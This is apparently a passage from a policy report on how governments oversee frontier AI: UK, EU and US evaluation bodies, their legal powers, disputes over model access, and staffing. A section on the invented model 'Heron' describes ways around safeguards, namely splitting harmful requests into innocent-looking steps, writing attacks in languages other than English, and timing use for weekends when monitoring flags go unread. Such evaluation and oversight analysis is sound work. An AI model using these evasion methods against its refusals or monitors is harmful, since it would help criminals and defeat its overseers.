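The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later took over part of the job. It began with a 2002 trial study of biometrics at the border, which drew on 35 outside experts. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service, while Physics Today counts 18 in 17 years. GAO clearly produced less than OTA, although OTA's count of 750 includes much shorter work and so isn't directly comparable. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people, with plans for up to 140.

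Congress gave OTA statutory authority for technology assessment but, as of 2020, had never given it to GAO. It instead directed GAO's work through reports attached to yearly spending bills. The law that created OTA remains in force, so Congress would only need to fund the office to reopen it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final act left the money out. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, favours both reviving OTA and strengthening GAO, with each specialising in different work.

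### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists to support the AI Office. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after it invited applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work in universities. At least four-fifths must be nationals of European Economic Area countries. The others include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning.

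The panel's independence rules are much stricter than anything visible in PCAST's membership. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement, and the public can read their declarations of interest. At least one member, Hjalmar Wijk, has read a developer's raw records, as one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents for METR in the summer.

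For an ordinary task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and can appoint two contributors and a *rapporteur*, who leads the work. It pays them if the AI Office requested the task. Members can also start work on their own initiative, apparently without a fee.

The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", for example by exceeding the threshold for training computation. A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must agree. The alert must identify a contact at the company and state the facts and the panel's reasons.

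The AI Office must provide a secure channel for alerts, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). But an alert does not compel an investigation. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit (European Commission, *Article 90*). The AI Office must also inform the Board of any measures that follow. Article 90 sets no deadline for deciding whether to act.

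If the Commission does act, the AI Office can evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and in the extreme case order the company to withdraw it, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, which makes them testers rather than advisers.

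Before voting on an alert, members may want to see the company's evidence. A rapporteur can ask for it with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the answer. Most voting members may therefore have to trust a colleague's account of confidential documents.

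An alert has force partly because it would be awkward to ignore 31 named experts. Its force also depends on whether the AI Office has staff free to follow it up, and Christoph thinks the Office has significantly fewer resources than its mandate requires. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That page, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

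### The case for advice

Advice can be very cheap. PCAST's members are volunteers, and the EU pays its experts by the task. A permanent office of analysts costs more. OTA's last full budget was about twice what Congress now gives the US testing centre, even before adjusting for inflation, though OTA had to cover subjects ranging from weapons to health care.

Advice can also be fast if the advisers are already in place. The adviser on Heron, the invented model, needed four days. But the EU took almost a year to fill its panel, and PCAST's first members were named 14 months after its relaunch. A government that waits for a crisis before it looks for advisers will probably get their advice after the crisis has ended.

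Advisers can deal with questions that no test of a model would settle. A tester can measure how often Heron breaks into practice networks, but the minister also needs to know whether hospitals can repair their systems in time and whether a public warning would help criminals more than it helps hospitals. Answering these questions takes knowledge of hospitals and criminals, but little access to Heron.

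Advice also doesn't have to wait for legislation. The Super Intelligence Force could commission a risk report at its first meeting even though it has no statutory authority and the president opposes new regulation. Legislators may need such a report to decide whether to pass a law.

### Ignored or out of date

Decision-makers can ignore advice, and sometimes they should. A minister may have good reasons, such as cost or a promise to voters, that the advisers were never asked to weigh. But outsiders often can't tell whether the minister considered the advice and rejected it or nobody read it. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints that most OTA studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse. Requiring a written reply by a fixed date would force somebody to read the advice and give a reason for rejecting it, while leaving the decision with the minister.

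Advice also goes out of date, and usually nobody has the job of updating it. PCAST's 2024 report responded to a request in Biden's executive order on AI. Nine months later Trump rescinded the order and set up a new council, which had no duty to maintain its predecessor's recommendations. Outdated advice is harder to spot than a broken reporting system, which companies notice when they can't file their reports. An official who finds an old report on AI risk two years later may not realise that the models it describes are no longer in use.

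### Do Heron's safeguards hold?

Advisers also depend on what other people have measured. Suppose the minister asks the same adviser whether Heron's safeguards will stop a criminal from using it to attack a hospital. Heron's developer, Tarn, has supplied a risk report in which it writes that outside testers spent 60 hours attacking Heron's refusals and found no reliable way past them.

The adviser can tell from the document's dates that the testers worked on an earlier version of the model, which Tarn has since retrained. The testers wrote all their attacks in English. Tarn's monitoring system flags suspicious accounts, but the adviser finds nobody named in the report who reads the flags at weekends. The adviser then rings an academic who got past the previous model's refusals by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, and learns that Tarn's testers never tried this.

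After two days, the adviser can tell the minister that Tarn has not shown that the safeguards hold. That finding is useful and may justify warning hospitals, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards fail. Retraining may have strengthened the refusals, and the academic's method may no longer work. To find out, somebody has to try the method on the version the public will get.

| The minister's question | What documents can tell the adviser | What needs a test |
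|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to get past the refusals? | How long Tarn's testers tried, with which methods and on which version | How long a new team needs on the release version |
| Will Tarn notice a criminal using Heron? | Who reads the flags, and when | Whether Tarn catches test accounts that behave like criminals |
| Has Tarn repaired a known weakness? | What Tarn changed, and on what date | Whether the old attack, or a variation of it, still works |
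| How much harm could follow if the safeguards fail? | What criminals did with earlier models, and how well hospitals are prepared | What Heron can do once its refusals are out of the way |

The US government goes beyond manufacturers' documents when it checks car safety. ABC News, comparing car safety with AI safety, points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results.

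The adviser's reading still saves the tester time, because it suggests starting with split requests, in languages other than English, on a Saturday. With Heron, the tester got past the refusals after seven hours. That would probably put off a bored teenager, but not a gang that expects a ransom from a hospital. The minister again needs the adviser's help to judge which of them the government should plan for.

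## Where to place a technical unit and what powers to give it

The tester who examined Heron had the model ten days before release because Tarn chose to hand it over. Had Tarn refused, the tester's next step would have depended on choices made when the government set up the unit: which department it belongs to, whether a law sets out its powers, and who can give its director orders. Britain, the EU and the United States chose differently, and all three ran into trouble in 2026.

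| | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | European Commission | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decisions | The AI Act | Decisions of the president and the Commerce Secretary |
| Power to demand access | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026, on certain grounds | None |
| Power to block a release | None | The Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though the Commerce Department can impose export controls |
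| Protection from political orders | None in law | Partial: the Act fixes the powers, but the Commission decides whether to use them | None in law |

On paper AISI and CAISSI are in almost the same position, which is easy to miss because they have had such different years.

### Britain: access by agreement

AISI spent its first years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Andy Burnham scrapped the department on his first day as Prime Minister in July 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham could move AISI by announcement because no statute ties it to a particular ministry.

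AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. AISI moved as a whole, so the move probably disrupted it less than the teams that the government split up.

In return, AISI now works closely with the person who makes the decisions. At the end of November it sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks, which he asked it to publish, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the move, since AISI's chief technology officer was already advising the Prime Minister.

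The move didn't give AISI any power over developers, which mattered in September when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

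A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it a change of policy. AISI's experience that month doesn't settle which account is right. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's latest model but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps the Americans had tested Astra first.

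By 12 October AISI was testing the newest models again, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that they included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap lasted a few weeks, and a developer can announce and release a model in less time than that.

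When the developer is foreign, voluntary access therefore requires agreement from both the company and its government. If either refuses, a British minister can argue the case but has no formal recourse.

### Should AISI become a regulator?

The September gap came while Britain was already arguing about AI law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China, and says it is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". But he announced only that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. He proposed no new powers for AISI.

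In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Polo added that even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and utilities, and not on AI companies. A policy director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, warned against heavy-handed regulation. At the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help.

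Polo complains that powers are missing, but that doesn't settle who should hold them. One answer is to make AISI a statutory regulator, a body whose duties and powers Parliament has written into law. Today Tarn could decline to share Heron, share an outdated version, or share the right one two days before release, and AISI could only ask again. A statute could set a deadline and a penalty. AISI would also no longer depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests, a dependence that METR's investigators found awkward at OpenAI.

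However, de Zoete attributes AISI's access to "trusted relationships", which might not survive if it could fine companies. Tarn's engineers will probably say more about Heron's weaknesses to a laboratory than to a body that could use what they say against their employer. A regulator also has to give notice, state reasons and defend its decisions in court, which takes staff away from testing.

It is less clear whether a statute would have helped in September. A British fine cannot lift an American export ban, but the White House had only made a request. A company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a good reason to refuse, at least for a model it meant to sell there.

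One compromise is to leave AISI as a laboratory and let another body demand models from developers and pass them to AISI for testing. AISI would then not have to decide penalties, although companies would soon work out where its results went. This looks like the better first step for Britain, because Parliament can give AISI more powers later, but it is hard to get a developer to talk freely again once it has stopped.

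### The EU: Articles 91 and 92

The AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel cooperation. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Act arranges them in steps.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and anything else needed to check whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. If Tarn counted fewer break-ins for Heron than the government tester did, the Commission could request the logs, the tools that Heron had, and the version that Tarn tested.

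Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can then demand access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. With Heron, the Office would normally read Tarn's logs first and ask for the model only if the logs were not enough. It has no standing right to test every frontier model before release.

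If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this arrangement to EU competition cases in which a company changes its behaviour and the investigation ends without a formal finding against it.

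The Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before demanding access or measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the Office describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the rules. Moving from dialogue to a request to an evaluation may work well against a company that has been hiding something for a year, but it is a slow way to learn about a model due out at the end of the month.

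The Act gives the Office some protection from political orders, because a commissioner can't abolish its powers by announcement, as Burnham abolished a ministry. But the Office is part of the Commission, whose leaders also have to negotiate with Washington over trade and defence, and nothing obliges them to use the Office's powers. The New Indian Express reported that an EU official admitted the bloc may hesitate to enforce them fully against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the Office operational independence, which suggests he thinks the Office lacks it.

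The Commission can at least fine AI developers directly, without going through 27 national authorities. Christoph thinks this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of EU data protection law. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, suggests that it may open cases quickly but take longer to issue fines. It opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, and others followed, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

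### Why the EU waited five months for Mythos

Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 and let a group of vetted institutions use it to find and fix software flaws before criminals could exploit them. The EU also lobbied for access, and in late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

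Anthropic then told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The June export controls then cut off ENISA, while some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview versions, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Washington later eased the restrictions but left foreign institutions' access unresolved. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

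For about four of those five months, the AI Office had no power to demand anything because Articles 91 and 92 were not yet in force. That explains most of the wait, but not the last five weeks. The Commission kept negotiating after 2 August, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the result. The Commission may have preferred to avoid a fight. Article 92 is also a poor fit for the case, because it is meant for checking a developer's compliance or investigating a systemic risk, and much of the talk about Mythos concerned finding flaws in Europe's own software.

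The larger difficulty is that a fine puts pressure on a company, but from June the US government was part of the obstacle. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos while US export controls applied, Anthropic would have had to either break American law or pay a European fine. OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on request in May, before the new powers existed, and the US government did not object.

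The Act may not cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States and the Act's duties mostly concern models on the EU market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even on his reading, the Act does not cover a model that stays in the United States and under its developer's control, however capable it is. An EU official conceded in October that a delay like the one over Mythos could happen again.

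### The US: a voluntary centre and a secret threshold

CAISI can test only what developers agree to share. The Biden administration set up the original institute under its 2023 executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Department kept the institute after Trump revoked the order, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was later able to change its mandate by announcement.

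In June 2026 Trump added a second system with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national-security officials builds a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which are critical-infrastructure companies that get early access so they can prepare. If Tarn wanted a group of banks to have Heron on 1 April, the government could ask for it from 2 March.

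Taking part is voluntary, as at CAISSI. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not cross the threshold.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, since its staff know what a serious cyberattack takes, and publishing the benchmark would tell attackers which skills the government worries about most. But if the NSA set the threshold too high and Heron fell below it, nobody outside could notice the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there is no outside check on either decision, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that is not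 chosen cannot know why.

Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which outside organisations run for the government. Their contracts restrict what other work they can do, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for partners. This would make the assessors independent of Tarn, but less so of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick them.

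The United States can also stop a model outright, and did so in June with the export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department holds that power, not CAISSI, which is part of the department. Of the three countries, the United States has so far used the strongest measure to stop a model, although its testers have the least security.

### Who runs the American centre?

In April 2026 the centre hired a director who was fired within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News. The head of NIST must also run laboratories and fight a budget cut, so no senior official works only on the centre.

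Also in April, CNA reported, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

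In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same change, partly carried out. The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, also answers to the White House, reporting to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

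Critics see a loss of independence, and fear that politics will influence decisions on subjects as serious as bioweapons and that somebody will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross's other work gives some support to these fears. His office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI, so one of the two men supervising the American testers also has a say in what foreign testers may see. The White House also has a stake in the results, because it has just signed an accord with the largest AI companies that relies on the companies' own evaluations and boards and on outside auditors. A bad result from CAISI would reflect poorly on that accord.

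Others see a gain in influence, and perhaps in funding. They can point to June, when the centre's tests had little effect on the decision over Mythos and Fable. Its arm's-length position had not given it influence, or much independence, since Lutnick could rewrite its mandate in a press release.

Both readings can be true, because a unit can gain influence while losing independence. That trade-off is acceptable for an adviser but bad for a tester, because a count of 22 networks out of 40 is useful only if nobody pressured the person who counted. Informal reporting makes the problem worse, since a formal reporting line leaves documents that Congress or a court can request, while an informal one may leave no record of who asked for what.

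Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government in 2026, and the Prime Minister then had AISI's warning published. The American centre has published nothing since June. It stopped before the October plan but after Lutnick's invitation in April, so the new reporting line may not be the cause. Still, the contrast suggests that distance from the leader's office matters less than whether unwelcome results that reach that office can still be published.

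### Bills to put the centre into law

Congress could settle some of this with a statute, and members have tried. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar body at NIST. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The centre still appears to have had no statute of its own in autumn 2026. Congress's known involvement that year was mainly to ask why the reports had stopped.

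Pressure for legislation continues. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. A law creating that duty could pass without changing the centre's status, and would produce many reports that someone in government would have to read.

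A statute that only wrote the present arrangement into law would do less than its supporters may hope. CAISSI would have a legal basis but would still need developers' permission to test their models. To prevent a repeat of what happened in 2026, a bill would have to protect the director from dismissal without cause, specify who receives the test results, and require developers to provide their models. Even then, Congress could withhold the centre's funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

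### What to check first in a new unit

An assessment of a technical unit's powers should start with what happens when somebody refuses it a model. If the unit has been running for a while, the details to check are who last refused it, how long the delay lasted and who resolved it. AISI's case involved a gap of some weeks and talks with Washington. If the unit is new, its founding document can be checked for a deadline, a penalty and the official who imposes it. A unit without these can still do good work, as AISI has, but it should plan for periods with no new model to test. Open-weight models help during those periods because no company or foreign government can withdraw a copy the unit has already downloaded.

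The check has to include refusals by foreign governments, because such refusals defeated both the British and the European arrangements. A country that depends on American models needs an understanding with Washington as much as with Anthropic or OpenAI, preferably in writing and before the next release.

After access, the next thing to consider is the director's job security. If a minister can dismiss the director without giving reasons, staff may soften awkward results. A fixed term helps, as does a written rule that results go unedited to a named list of people, including someone outside the minister's office, such as the chair of a parliamentary committee. A minister can grant both protections without a new law, but the next minister can then remove them. A unit that expects to deliver bad news should therefore ask for them in statute while it still has support in the legislature.

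## Hiring, paying and keeping technical staff

A unit with access to Heron still needs people who can test it. Nearly all of them could earn more elsewhere, and ordinary civil service rules on recruitment, pay and vetting suit them badly. AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all rely on exceptions to those rules.

### Roles

Testing Heron's hacking ability requires a research engineer and a security specialist. The engineer writes the software that runs the model against the 40 practice networks and records each attempt. The specialist judges whether a break-in would have worked on a real hospital's network. Testing for pathogen risks requires a domain scientist, in this case a biologist, to write the tasks and mark the answers. A programme manager agrees with the others on what the test should establish and makes sure the minister gets the result before the release date.

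The programme manager is the easiest role to leave out. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who knows frontier AI well enough to challenge the researchers and recommend stopping work that isn't making progress. An enforcement body needs other staff too. The AI Office is also recruiting lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists who track companies' replies and notice missed deadlines.

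Officials and experts interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and a field such as biosecurity are exceedingly rare. They added that specialists from two fields need longer than a crisis lasts to learn each other's technical language. A unit that can't find one person with both skills should therefore put an engineer and a biologist on the same team well before a crisis.

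A government employer also has to recognise a good candidate. NIST accepts only experience, paid or unpaid, as a qualification for its testing posts, and a degree does not count. That helps independent researchers, some of whom have only a bachelor's degree, but somebody has to judge their experience. According to the Institute for Law & AI, federal hiring managers often know too little about AI to do so quickly. AISI gives candidates a take-home exercise, which a serving programme manager discusses with them. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make niche talent harder to spot. The likely reason is that hiding a researcher's name also hides their published work.

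### Hiring routes

Wallich credits part of AISI's success to "class approvals", which AISI piloted to hire specialists faster while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Judging by the name, one approval covers a whole class of posts, so managers don't have to seek permission for each. AISI still puts programme manager candidates through a screening call, an exercise and three more interviews, so the time saved must come mostly from reduced paperwork.

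In the United States, ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The American centre has instead used *direct-hire authority*, which lets NIST fill jobs in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. These jobs offer little security, which might make someone with a permanent university post hesitate. NIST can extend an appointment for up to four years without a new competition, but it may also impose a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. The centre also uses guest researchers and collaborates with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

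The US Tech Force hires its technologists under *Schedule A*, a set of exceptions that let agencies skip the usual competition. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, recruits and assesses the candidates, but each agency must hire and pay for its own. An older scheme for graduates of all disciplines seems to have worked in much the same way. In its last ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job, probably in part because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. The Tech Force had planned a first full cohort of 1,000 by September 2026. By November it had hired nearly 500 engineers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

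A fast hiring route helps only if there are vacancies. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, from cyber to chemistry and biology, and none was hiring.

### Pay

NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised an AI research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025. The upper figure was that year's ceiling for most federal salaries, so NIST could not offer more. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) listed a slightly higher range two months later. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, has the best published salary range for the AI Office.

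| Employer | Yearly pay | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) | Most offers: base salary plus technical allowance, before pension | August 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| CAISSI | $121,785–$197,200 | Salary of a research engineer or scientist | February 2026 | NIST |
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 | Salaries in job adverts, with very little tax to pay | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
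| AI industry | Over $500,000 | Median software engineer | March 2026 | Salvador and colleagues |
| Top AI companies | $1 million or more | Whole packages that technical staff can easily earn | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |

At $1.35 to the pound, top pay at AISI and CAISI is almost the same. CAISI, the American centre, has few testers mainly because its budget is small, and much less because AISI offers each person more.

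AISI reaches these salaries by adding a technical allowance to civil service base pay. At the highest level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base pay of £74,605. AISI can offer this because it places such posts outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists. But the allowance doesn't count towards the pension, so AISI contributes 28.97% of base pay only. At the top level that is about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if the same percentage applied to the whole salary.

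None of this comes close to what the top companies pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a separate pay system for national-security AI posts, exempt from the federal caps, and notes that Congress has already loosened pay rules for cyber specialists in defence. That would help recruit engineers who would accept $300,000 but not $197,000. It wouldn't attract many people with an offer of several million, and those who do come must want something else from the job. AISI advertises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines, and the chance to publish. An engineer at Tarn can examine Heron closely before release, but probably can't do the same with its rivals.

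Higher pay also means fewer people unless the budget grows. Suppose each employee costs a total of $300,000 a year, a round figure a little below IFP's estimate for the American centre. With $10 million a year, a unit can afford 33 people if it spends nothing on computing power, or 25 if it spends a quarter of the money on computing. If it instead raises the cost per person to $500,000 to attract better candidates, it can afford 20 people, with nothing left for computing. The American centre had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

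Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre needed more resources to recruit testers, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the committee approved unanimously in June would provide $20 million a year, enough for 66 people in the illustration. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Transformer reports that a spending ceiling set by another committee kept the bill at $20 million.

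### What slowed the AI Office

The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. But in autumn 2025 the unit still had no head, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed in December 2024.

Transformer found several reasons why the EU struggled to hire technical staff. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. Rigid pay scales left little room to improve an offer. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and managers were under pressure to balance hires across the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, who advises on EU staffing, thought this balance was more likely an unspoken political wish than a written rule.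 Many European AI specialists had also moved to the United States or preferred London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most. AISI competed with the same companies for the same scarce specialists, yet had about 250 staff by August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It could hire nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it started with more than twice the Office's funding. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also credited its freedom from much of Whitehall's bureaucracy. All three probably helped, but only removing the Office's nationality rule would require a change in EU staff law.

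The Office had more than 125 staff at the time and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025. The later official figure of more than 140 suggests it fell short, either because it hired too few people or because others left.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces a larger next round of about 40 posts, to be filled during 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. The posts are for *contract agents*, whom the Commission employs for a limited time outside its permanent civil service. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. Applications closed on 8 September 2026.

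The call covers many technical skills, including red-teaming, chip supply chains and forecasting. But the 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission gives no breakdown. It also doesn't promise to fill the posts, because the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget from 2028 could lead it to postpone or stop recruitment. When a vacancy arises, officials search the database of applicants and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. A security researcher who applied in September may hear nothing until well into 2027, and the Office has already lost candidates because of shorter waits.

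### Security clearance

Vetting can take longer than recruitment. In the United States, a Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Investigators have to interview the candidate's relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, which is little compared with a salary, so the delay is the bigger problem. In September 2026, about 250 prospective recruits to CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks, were waiting for clearance.

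An *interim clearance* lets a recruit start after a first check of the paperwork and can save several months. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies also differ on past drug use, and one may overlook use from years ago that another treats as disqualifying. This matters when many candidates come from Silicon Valley.

Foreign experts face a harder barrier. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad, and those who haven't become citizens can't get a security clearance. CAISI requires citizenship for all its jobs, even though its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it turns away people who could do much of its work without access to classified information. Some caution is justified because testers handle unreleased models and unpatched software flaws. But background checks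 could reduce some of that risk without excluding every foreigner.

AISI is more flexible and may hire people of any nationality, though the programme manager needs a security clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Wallich says that vetting can keep experts who arrived more recently from sharing what they know in classified discussions. One remedy is to decide for each post whether it requires access to secrets. A recent arrival from Canada could try to get past Heron's refusals, while a cleared colleague compares the results with intelligence about criminal gangs. The unit would then need enough cleared staff to pass findings between the two kinds of work, which is a burden for a team of 20.

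### Keeping people

When staff leave, the effort spent hiring them is wasted. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left CISA in the first months of President Trump's second term, as his administration cut costs. In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and might take a year to hire them. By November CISA had added more than 200 and waived its hiring limits. Representative James Walkinshaw warned that former staff would be hard to win back after officials had publicly criticised the agency. CISA needs many of the same skills as an AI testing unit, so the American centre must now compete with another federal employer for staff.

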